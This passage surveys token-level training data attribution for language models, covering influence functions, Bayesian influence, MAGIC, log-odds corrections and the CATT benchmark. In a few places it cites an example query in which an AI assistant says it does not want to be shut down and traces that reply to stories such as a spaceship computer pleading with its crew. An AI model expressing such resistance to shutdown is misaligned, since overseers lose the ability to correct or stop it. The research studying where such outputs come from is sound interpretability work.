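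Grosse and colleagues learned little from whether a single token's score was positive or negative, and they use the maps only to see which part of a sequence matters. The example above shows one way a sign can mislead, since text that makes the document more influential can have a negative score.

### Erasing a token as a target or as an input

Under a definition closer to deletion, a token's influence is how the trained parameters would differ if that token had been absent from the sequence. In training, each token is both a target that the model predicts from the text before it and an input that the model uses to predict the text after it. Grosse and colleagues erase these two roles separately.

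To erase a token as a target, they drop its term from the loss and leave the text as it is. The token's score is then the influence of that one prediction:

$$\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\big[-\log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)\big].$$

To avoid computing a separate gradient for every token, they move the parameters a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)$, which makes the query more probable, and run the model on the training sequence before and after the move. Each token's score is approximately the change in its log-probability divided by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and the log-probability of "hydrogen" rises from −1.2000 to −1.1995, "hydrogen" scores 0.5. A training token is thus influential as a target if the move that makes the query more probable also makes that token more probable.

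Target scores and token-wise scores divide the same total in different ways. The total can be laid out in a grid with a row for each position where the model applies its weights and a column for each token it predicts. Each cell holds the part of the document's influence that comes from one prediction through the weights at one position. A token-wise score is the sum of a row, and a target score is the sum of a column. In the example above, the 0.2 that disappeared from token 2's output gradient was in token 2's row but in the columns of later words.

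Erasing an input token is harder to define than erasing a target, which can simply be given a weight of zero in the loss. Deleting the input token moves every later token forward one place and may leave a sentence that no one would write. Replacing it with another token adds that token's effects. Grosse and colleagues found no satisfactory definition and settled for zeroing the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. This isn't equivalent to removing the token, because its position still takes part in attention and the network hasn't learned to treat zeros as a missing word. In practice they compute a derivative, so the score estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding slightly.

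They compare the three kinds of map on the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", where "Water is composed of" is the prompt and the last three words are the completion. The most influential sequence is a passage about hydrogen cars that contains nearly the same sentence. Because of the shift, the token-wise map gives a high score to "of", which looks irrelevant. Erasing inputs gives the highest score to "water", and erasing targets gives it to "hydrogen". Together, the two erasures show more clearly what the model could have learned from the sentence, which is to predict "hydrogen" in a context that includes "water".

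The other comparison uses an AI assistant's reply that it does not want to be shut down. One of the most influential sequences is a story about a man dying of thirst in front of a snake. The token-wise map highlights words such as "he" and "well", while erasing targets highlights "monster" and "anything to drink". The latter make more sense to a reader, but two examples can't show that they had more effect on the model.

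The distinction between targets and inputs also matters when filtering training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They cite Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence can vary widely within a document as one reason to filter tokens instead of documents. They used a classifier to identify medical tokens. In one version they left these tokens out of the loss but kept them in the input, and in another they also replaced them with a placeholder.

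They then fine-tuned the finished models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, models trained with replacement needed about four times as many tokens to get there as models trained with only the loss changed. Models therefore seem to learn something from words in their input that they are never trained to predict. Blocking attention to a token also erases it as an input, because no other position can then use it. *Surprise Masking* (2026) compares leaving tokens out of the loss with leaving them out and also blocking attention to them.

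Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that short stretches of text inside a document can matter. They estimated how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models. It would need about 1/30 as much training as a model trained with whole documents removed, and less than 1/7,000 as much as one trained with single tokens replaced. Some of the medical knowledge evidently came from medical phrases in documents that the document filter had let through. But the classifier chose tokens by their subject, not their influence, so these results don't test the influence maps.

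### What the maps showed

Grosse and colleagues published their maps in 2023 for four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In some sequences, the influence came from a single phrase or sentence. For example, one reply they studied was an assistant's joke in which Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and makes Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, the most influential sequence was a post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination, and the influence was concentrated on the words it shared with the reply.

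It is difficult to tell from the published maps how common such concentration is, because Grosse and colleagues filtered out the most extreme cases. If $c_t$ is the token-wise score at position $t$, they measured concentration by

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t c_t^2}}{\sum_t |c_t|}.$$

The ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, 0.58 if three do, and 0.04 if all 512 do. Grosse and colleagues marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio was above two-thirds, which roughly means that one or two tokens dominate. Such sequences often looked irrelevant to the query, and they don't know whether the cause is an error in the method or a real effect. Unless they note otherwise, the sequences they print are the top ones that passed this filter.

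The larger models' top sequences matched the query in theme more than in wording. For the reply about being shut down, the smallest model's top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query. One of these, about the Israeli parliament, had nothing else in common with the query. The 52-billion-parameter model's top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work, describes the large model's themes as survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

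An arithmetic problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends showed a similar change. The influential sequence for the small model came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold an elevator car, while one for the large model calculated an average number of friends step by step. Influence also carried across languages more strongly in larger models. When Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, the English sequences that had influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

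There were two exceptions. For simple facts, such as the name of the index that measures inflation, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer. For famous quotations, the top 100 sequences contained nearly the same passage at every model size.

Influence is harder to trace to a single sentence when it comes from a document's theme. The story of the man and the snake has no sentence about an AI or about being switched off. If the story affected the assistant's reply, it presumably did so through a situation that takes the whole passage to set up. Dividing the story's influence score still gives each sentence a number, but that number may not measure any effect the sentence has alone.

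The choice of layers also affects how concentrated a map looks. Because the influence splits by layer as well as by position, Grosse and colleagues could rank sequences using only the lower, middle or upper third of the network. For the inflation query, the top sequences from the lower and upper thirds both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index", while the top sequence from the middle third lacked the phrase but discussed consumer confidence, house prices and other economic measures. In general, the middle layers gave more thematic matches and spread the influence over more tokens. A method that uses only the last layer to save computation would therefore tend to favour sequences that share words with the query, and might overstate the importance of a few tokens.

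Later researchers have used similar maps mainly to decide what to show a reader. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranks documents for several models, most with 1 to 2 billion parameters. From each of the top three documents, it prints only the sentences whose average token score is at least a tenth of the document's highest token score. In the four-token example, the threshold would be 0.1, so the opening sentence, which averages 0.55, would be printed and the closing sentence would not.

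Anders and colleagues' rule favours sentences whose influence is spread over many words, so it can exclude the sentence with the most influential token. If that token scores 1 and the other 19 tokens in its sentence score 0, the average is 0.05 and the rule excludes the sentence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the earlier token scores as a visualisation tool and uses token scores, with a correction based on log-odds, to rank documents.

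### The order of words

Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before Washington's name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote their own training sequences about things the model could not know and computed the influence each would have. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and only the name counted as the output.

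Rewording the sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Removing the name reduced the influence to almost nothing. The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", states the same fact but had much less influence than the original. Its remaining influence came from the name alone, because removing the words about the presidency made no difference. The pattern was the same for an invented substance called gleem, composed of hydrogenium and oxium.

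The effect extended beyond short statements of fact to translation. For a translation from English into Mandarin, most of the top sequences had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first in these sequences reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so little of the remaining influence can have come from the pairing of the two languages.

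They suggest that this happens because a transformer's lower layers begin processing the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the details of the next word. "Zorald Pfaff" at the start of a sentence therefore mainly affects how the lower layers represent the name, but answering the question requires the upper layers to produce it. The two groups of layers have separate weights, so an update to one does not directly change the other.

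A sentence can state a fact plainly and still be almost uncoloured on a map of influence. "George Washington was the first President" supports the model's answer, so corroborative attribution should return it. But a low influence score suggests that training on the sentence did little to make the model produce the name when asked for the first president.

Influence scores describe small changes around the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues caution that a model might still learn a fact in both directions over a full training run. Experiments that train models have mostly found the same limit, known as the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" and then asked who directed it. Models with ordinary next-token training answered almost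 none of these reversed questions correctly.

Training that hid parts of each sentence and made the model fill them in worked better. With this training, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 45% accuracy on invented celebrities. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. This fits the distinction between targets and inputs, since the models learned to produce a name only if it had been a target.

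However, the name need not be a target in a sentence about the fact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob" and asked who Bob's wife was. Its success rate was close to zero. When they added lines such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about the marriage, the rate rose to 50%. The model still had to learn about the marriage from "Alice's husband is Bob", so that sentence's contribution to the reversed answer depends on the other text in the training data.

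## Other definitions of a token's influence, and tests by retraining

A token-wise score is a share of a document's influence, so it depends on how one divides the document's gradient. Three more recent methods avoid this division by defining a single training token's influence from the loss on that token given the text before it. They therefore treat the token as a target, not as an input. If a passage names a town and continues "She moved there in 1921", the town's name gets no credit for helping the model predict "1921".

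### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the curvature matrix by looking at many slightly different versions of the model. They vary the parameters around their trained values, record the loss on every token in each version, and see which losses rise and fall together. The influence of a training token $x$ on a query token $y$ is

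$$\mathrm{BIF}(x,y) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_x(\theta),\,\ell_y(\theta)\big),$$

where $\ell_x(\theta)$ is the loss on $x$ under parameters $\theta$, and the covariance runs over the versions. A version is more likely to enter the sample if it predicts the training data well and stays close to the trained parameters $\theta^s$. Its probability is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big),$$

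where the sum runs over the training data and $\gamma$ sets how close the versions stay.

The covariance measures influence because versions that predict $x$ badly become rarer when $x$ gets more weight in the sum. If those versions also predict $y$ badly, the average loss on $y$ falls at a rate equal to the covariance.

For example, suppose four versions give the training token losses of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and the query token losses of 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1. The covariance is 0.033, so the BIF is −0.033. A negative value means that more weight on the training token would make the query token more probable. The influence scores above use the opposite sign convention. The correlation, which ignores how much each loss varies, is 0.91.

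Kreer and colleagues sampled 5,000 versions of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, by repeatedly taking a small training step, adding random noise and pulling the parameters back towards their starting point. Each version gives the losses on all tokens at once, so they could fill in a table with a row for every training token and a column for every query token. Strong correlations linked words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". As with normalised scores for sentences, a high correlation does not mean a large effect.

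If the loss near the trained parameters were shaped like a simple bowl, the BIF would be roughly the damped influence function plus smaller correction terms. Kreer and colleagues add that summing a row of the table over the query tokens recovers EK-FAC's version of per-token influence. The sum is, to a first approximation, the target score apart from the sign. The usual EK-FAC map shows token-wise scores instead, so the two maps would differ even if both calculations were exact.

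Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF and EK-FAC on one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, in which an AI assistant describes its objective function. They scored 400 training sequences, and neither method's top three made much sense to a reader. The BIF's top sequences mostly shared tokens with the query, such as full stops, or had near matches, such as "myself" for "my". Kreer and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the two methods define influence differently. They also found that EK-FAC's scores sometimes changed when they repeated the calculation, probably because it estimates curvature from outputs sampled from the model.

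For image classifiers, the two methods sometimes gave the same image influences of opposite sign. When the query was a photograph of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, since oranges could help a model recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell a lemon from an orange.

Kreer and colleagues also ran a retraining test for text. They fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter Pythia model separately on each of 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The BIF's LDS was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain comparison of gradients. This was the BIF's best result after a wide search over sampling settings. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling versions of a language model well.

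The test provides little evidence about whether the table's individual entries are right. The covariance of two sequences' average losses equals the average covariance over all pairs of tokens, one from each sequence. Errors in individual entries can cancel in that average, so the scores for sequences could be good even if the entries were wrong.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, did remove single units, but in a toy model. They trained a small linear network to list the features of animals and plants, then retrained it with one object left out. The effects on the other objects followed a pattern similar to the BIF's estimates. The influence could change sign during training. Examples of dogs helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, then hindered it while it was separating mammals from birds.

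### Training towards and away from the output

The influence formula gives the same score if the training text and the query are swapped, because the curvature matrix is symmetric. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that real influence is also roughly symmetric. If so, one can find the training texts that influenced an output by training the model a little on that output and checking which training texts it then predicts differently.

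Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. Starting from the trained model, they take ten steps that make the output more probable, which gives parameters $\theta_-$ (because its loss goes down). From the same starting point, they take ten steps that make it less probable, which gives $\theta_+$. The score of the training token $x_t$ is

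$$\sigma(x_t) = \big|\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta_-) - \log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta_+)\big|.$$

If the token's log-probability is −1.9 after training towards the output and −2.3 after training away from it, the token scores 0.4.

This is close to Grosse and colleagues' shortcut for target scores, which compares log-probabilities before and after a small move towards the query. Berdoz and colleagues use a cruder approximation of the curvature matrix that keeps only its diagonal entries. They also drop the sign, so a token that made the output less probable can score as highly as one that made it more probable.

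Because the token scores are absolute values, they also no longer add up to the score of the whole sample, which is the absolute change in its average loss. If one token's log-probability rises by 0.4 and another's falls by 0.4, each token scores 0.4, but the two changes cancel in the sample's average loss.

Berdoz and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and another on books from Project Gutenberg, using samples of 256 tokens. They then took one more training step on each method's top samples and measured how much the output's probability changed, in either direction, as a percentage of its original value. For the Wikipedia model, their method's top ten samples changed the probability by 78%, compared with 57% for BM25's and 9% for random ones. BM25's single top sample changed it more than theirs did (159% compared with 134%). For the books model,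 their method's top 20 samples changed the probability by 471%, compared with 259% for those chosen by Gecko, which matches texts by meaning. The test suits their method because both ignore the direction of the change.

For four outputs of the book model, they also deleted each method's top 20, 50 or 100 samples and retrained from scratch. The loss on the outputs rose most when they deleted the samples their own method ranked highest. This is stronger evidence, but neighbouring samples overlap by half, so the text of a deleted sample stays in the training data unless its neighbours are deleted too.

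Both tests concern whole samples. For tokens, Berdoz and colleagues give only highlighted examples. In one, the model wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome". The top sample contained the same phrase, and the tokens in that phrase had the highest scores. They say that token-level attribution "remains unverified beyond observed loss changes".

### Differentiating through the whole training run

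Both of these methods start from the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead calculate how each training unit affected the run that produced the model. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that training on the same data always gives the same model. They also multiply the loss on each unit $i$ by a weight $w_i$, which is normally 1. The query's loss at the end of training is then a function $f(w)$ of the weights, and MAGIC computes

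$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=(1,\dots,1)}.$$

This is the rate at which the query's final loss would have changed if the same run had given unit $i$ slightly more weight. To predict the effect of removing a set of units $S$, one adds up the derivatives, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) do in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*:

$$f(\text{without } S) - f(\text{with } S) \approx -\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

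MAGIC finds the derivatives by working backwards through training, starting with the query gradient at the final parameters. At each step, it computes how the weights of the units in that step affected the next set of parameters, then carries the gradient back to the parameters before the step. A unit's influence is the sum of its contributions over all the steps that used it.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and the query returns its final value. Text A moves the parameter halfway to 2, and text B then moves it halfway to 4, so it goes from 0 to 1 to 2.5. A moved the parameter by 1, but B's step halves that difference, so A's influence on the final value is 0.5, and B's is 1.5. Removing either text alone lowers the final value by exactly that text's influence, but removing both lowers it by 2.5, which is more than the sum of their influences, 2.

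Real models show the same weakness. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, the LDS was close to 1 for both image and language models, but it fell as they removed more, up to 20%. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and in many standard set-ups it doesn't. One remedy is to start from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but then the data from those steps get no scores.

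*Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), implements MAGIC with a weight on each token. Quirke and colleagues first compared methods on whole sequences. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on reduced data and computed the LDS for 50 queries.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
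| SOURCE | A few segments of training, with gradients and curvature held constant in each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | One finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

These figures do not measure token-level accuracy. The gap between the methods also depends on which question is asked, because MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular run, while EK-FAC and TrackStar do not account for the order in which that run used the data.

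To test scores for individual tokens, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The query was the model's performance on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They scored every training token with MAGIC, removed the top 10% and retrained. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Bergson removes a token by setting its weight in the loss to zero, so the token stays in the input and the order of the data does not change.

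Unlike Rathi and Radford's filter, which chose tokens by subject, this experiment removed tokens because of their influence scores. But the top 10% is 13 million tokens, and millions of them could have had no effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether scoring tokens was better than scoring sequences, because Quirke and colleagues do not report the effect of removing the same number of tokens as whole high-scoring sequences, or at random from within those sequences. The highest-scoring tokens may do well largely because they come from the right documents.

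Testing units one at a time takes many more training runs per unit. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment that removed 50 training sequences individually from the data for GPT-2 small. Averaging out the randomness of training took 50 repetitions, for a total of 2,550 runs.

The Bergson result also applies only to fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used Bergson to test MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch, scoring blocks of 512 tokens. In an 86-million-parameter model, the gradient grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies the gradient by more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 and 0.168 in two runs. With 12 retrained models per run, neither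 was distinguishable from chance.

Shorter stretches worked much better. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues attributed only the next 100 training steps from each of four saved copies of a 152-million-parameter model, taken at different points in training. The median LDS was at least 0.86 for all four and at least 0.99 for three. These attributions measure a block's effect on the model over 100 steps, which may be very different from its effect on the finished model.

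### Whether the definitions should agree

The bidirectional score and the BIF summed over the query both approximate the target score, if one ignores signs. A large disagreement between them would therefore suggest that at least one approximation is poor.

MAGIC can give a different answer without either method being wrong. In the example with texts A and B, A raised the parameter's final value by 0.5. But the finished model's parameter is 2.5, and A pulls it towards 2, so giving A more weight now would lower it. A's influence is therefore positive when measured over the training run and negative when measured at the finished model. The two definitions agree if the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it, which is not true of large language models.

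Even MAGIC's own scores change from one run to another. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns across types of data were more stable. For example, worked arithmetic problems were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Because the block rankings from different runs are nearly unrelated, a method that does not depend on the details of one run can't match them all.

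The broadest measurement of agreement between methods covers documents and includes none of these three methods. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information generally ranked documents very differently. Even among gradient methods, adding a curvature matrix produced rankings that were almost uncorrelated with those from comparing gradients directly.

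Schoenegger and Roth found more agreement when they tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. For methods of the same kind, accuracy was often above 75%. However, Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule could reverse the first method's ranking. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would pass this test, so it may overstate how much the methods agree about which documents helped.

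## How averaging over a document hides the sentence that matters

Token scores can also help rank whole documents. If one sentence in a document states a fact and twenty do not, a gradient method may score that sentence highly and still rank the document low, because the other sentences lower the average. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues argue that this is one of two reasons gradient methods miss so many documents that state a fact. They tested the idea with made-up facts, so that they would know exactly which documents a model had learned each fact from.

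### Invented facts

The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) uses a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for its two tasks. In the Function Bindings task, each fact is about an imaginary function that returns the same value for every whole number. The names of the function and the value are new tokens, written here as f7 and v7. Another language model wrote the training documents, which include tutorials, cheat sheets and test files, each about 110 to 170 words long. The test prompt is "The output of f7(23) is", and the documents never use that wording or the test inputs.

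In the Rule Routings task, each fact is a rule for sending one kind of object to a queue called Cedar or Birch. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch and any other suitcase goes to Cedar, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document lists eight sorted cases and then states the rule. The test question is about a "valise" with a combination of properties that the documents never show.

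Existing benchmarks for tracing facts differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a method does well on one and badly on another. Yu and colleagues instead vary the number of documents per fact (from 1 to 50) and the number of facts (from 25 to 100). For Function Bindings, they can also add one look-alike for every real document. Each look-alike is a single line, such as "The output of g7(41) is v7", that copies the wording of the question and ends in the right answer but is about a different function.

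The table shows recall on Function Bindings with 50 facts. Recall is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method places in its top $N$. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with look-alikes.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK, with look-alikes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
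| EK-FAC, with look-alikes | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| BM25, with look-alikes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Both gradient methods got worse as more documents repeated the same fact, and they nearly failed when there were look-alikes. On Rule Routings, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. The number of facts mattered less for most methods, though EK-FAC's recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

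The effect of repetition in the table is hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps however many documents they used. The model therefore trained on a lone document 200 times but on each of fifty documents only four times. Much of TRAK's decline also comes from compressing each gradient from 130 million entries into 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues used about 127,000 numbers instead, recall with fifty documents rose from 0.07 to 0.51.

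If fifty documents state the same fact, deleting one would change little, so a low score for each could be correct. But irrelevant documents should score even lower, and recall depends only on how the documents rank.

BM25 does well because the function's name appears only in the question and in the documents about that function. Jiao and colleagues found a similar gap on real facts adapted from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark. BM25 placed about 80% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while no gradient method exceeded 23% on either of two models with about a billion parameters. A benchmark that word matching nearly solves can show that a gradient method has improved, but not that it is preferable to a search engine. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a set of 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles meant to be harder to solve by word matching, with reworded versions of the sources and decoys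 on the same topics.

### Dilution

Suppose a document has 400 tokens, of which ten score 2.0 and the rest score 0. Its average token score is 20/400, or 0.05. A document on another subject in which every token scores 0.06 would rank above it. Yu and colleagues call this dilution. Their remedy is to average only the highest token-wise scores in each document:

$$s_k(d,q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T_k} \tau_t(d,q),$$

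where $\tau_t(d,q)$ is the token-wise score at position $t$ of document $d$ for the query $q$, and $T_k$ contains the $k$ positions with the highest scores. With $k=10$, the first document scores 2.0 and the second scores 0.06, which reverses their order.

Adding up the token scores gives the same ranking as averaging them when the two documents are equally long (here, 20 against 24), but can give a very different one when their lengths differ. The real documents in Function Bindings have about 240 tokens and the look-alikes have about 12. A look-alike with a total score of 1.2 averages 0.1, so it ranks above a real document with a total of 20, which averages 0.083. The usual influence formula adds up a document's token scores, so part of the damage from look-alikes comes from dividing by length.

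Averaging only the top ten token scores ignores negative scores. A document with ten tokens at 2.0 and ten at −2.0 has no estimated influence overall, but its top-ten score is 2.0. This method can rank documents better, but its scores don't estimate what would happen if someone removed a document. It also tends to favour long documents, which have more tokens that might score highly by chance. When CATT compares real documents with look-alikes, the long documents are the correct ones, so its results do little to reveal this bias.

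### Tokens that the model already predicts well

The second reason concerns the loss. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, its ordinary training loss on that token, known as the cross-entropy loss, is $-\log p$. One can also measure the odds of the token, $p/(1-p)$, which are 99 to 1 when $p$ is 0.99. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p, \qquad L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -\log p + \log(1-p).$$

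Both depend on the model's parameters only through $p$. By the chain rule, each gradient is therefore the gradient of $p$ multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to $p$:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p, \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{odds}} = -\left(\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right)\nabla_\theta p = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

Comparing the two gives

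$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{odds}}.$$

The gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Relative to the log-odds gradient, a token with $p=0.5$ keeps half its weight under the ordinary loss, and a token with $p=0.99$ keeps 1%, even if the second token is the one that contains the fact. The log-odds gradient doesn't shrink this way. Its length, measured at the model's raw output scores before they become probabilities, is always between 1 and 1.42.

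Akyürek and colleagues suspected the same saturation in their fact-tracing benchmark, but here it occurs in single tokens. It is severe in CATT because the model has nearly memorised the documents. A cheat sheet that gives v7 in every row also makes the later mentions easy to predict from the earlier ones.

TRAK, by Park and colleagues, uses log-odds gradients because they turn the problem into logistic regression, for which good attribution formulas exist. It then multiplies each document's score by a factor of one minus the average probability of the document's tokens, which roughly restores the ordinary loss. In CATT, that average was above 0.99 for the real documents and about 0.8 for the look-alikes, so the factor favoured look-alikes roughly twentyfold, and TRAK ranked a look-alike first for every question. When Yu and colleagues dropped the factor, recall with one document per fact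 rose from 0.01 to 0.85, but with fifty documents per fact it was still 0.00.

One theoretical objection to the correction is that its score no longer follows from the derivation of the influence formula, which uses the gradient of the loss that trained the model. If the model already gives a token probability 0.99, extra weight on that token would move the parameters very little, so the ordinary loss gives the right result for the finished model. The log-odds gradient describes roughly how strongly the token would move the parameters if the model were still unsure of it, as it was early in training. Yu and colleagues also combine this gradient with a curvature matrix that still comes from the ordinary loss. Retraining would test whether the corrected score is a better guide to what taught the model.

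TracIn uses snapshots from earlier in training, which might seem a more principled solution, but with the ordinary loss its recall averaged only 0.21 on Function Bindings without look-alikes. However, the first of its eight snapshots came an eighth of the way through training, when the model may already have predicted most tokens well.

### What each correction adds

Yu and colleagues illustrate both corrections with Grad-Dot, a plain comparison of gradients, on one model trained with look-alikes and fifty documents per fact. Recall was 0.01 with the ordinary loss and all tokens. It rose to 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, to 0.35 with log-odds and all tokens, and to 1.00 with log-odds and the top ten tokens. Averaged over all the training sets, using both corrections raised recall for each of the six methods, by 35 points (TrackStar) to 72 points (Grad-Dot).

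The next table separates the effects more clearly. It shows averages for 50 facts and different numbers of documents per fact, including a version that sums the log-odds scores of all tokens without dividing by length.

| Task and method | Ordinary loss, average | Ordinary loss, top ten | Log-odds, average | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
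| Function Bindings, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With look-alikes, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With look-alikes, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rule Routings, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rule Routings, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Changing the loss is almost enough by itself when there are no look-alikes, and nearly enough with look-alikes if one also stops dividing by length. Much of the apparent benefit of top-token selection with look-alikes therefore comes from correcting for length. The best evidence for dilution itself is EK-FAC's rise from 0.59 to 0.89 on Function Bindings without look-alikes, because that test uses documents of similar length and the ordinary loss.

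TrackStar reached only 0.13 with look-alikes even after both corrections. Its normalisation favours short texts, and selecting tokens doesn't undo that. Yu and colleagues think this explains the result but have not tested the explanation.

Rule Routings remains difficult for every gradient method. One likely reason is that every document in the task contains the words "Cedar" and "Birch", so finding the answer word does not identify the rule. In Function Bindings, by contrast, only the documents about f7 and their look-alikes contain v7.

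These tests all use single-token answers. For such a query, switching the query's own loss to log-odds multiplies every document's score by the same number, so rankings by Grad-Dot or EK-FAC don't change. With a longer answer, the switch would change how much each answer token counts. "Washington" after "George" would count about as much as the token before it, although the sources had most of their effect earlier in the answer. No one has tested whether the switch helps or hurts with longer answers.

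### What the highlighted tokens show

The corrections also change which tokens score highest. For one Rule Routings document, the ordinary loss gave its highest scores mostly to item names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the highest scores fell on the outcome words, and the document ranked 12th. In Function Bindings, the answer token filled 5 to 11 times as many of Grad-Dot's top ten places as its share of the text would predict, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times under the ordinary loss.

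The token scores may improve document ranking only by picking out words that identify the right document, so a better ranking does not prove that the highlighted tokens caused the answer. Yu and colleagues note that a token's score is not the effect of deleting that token.

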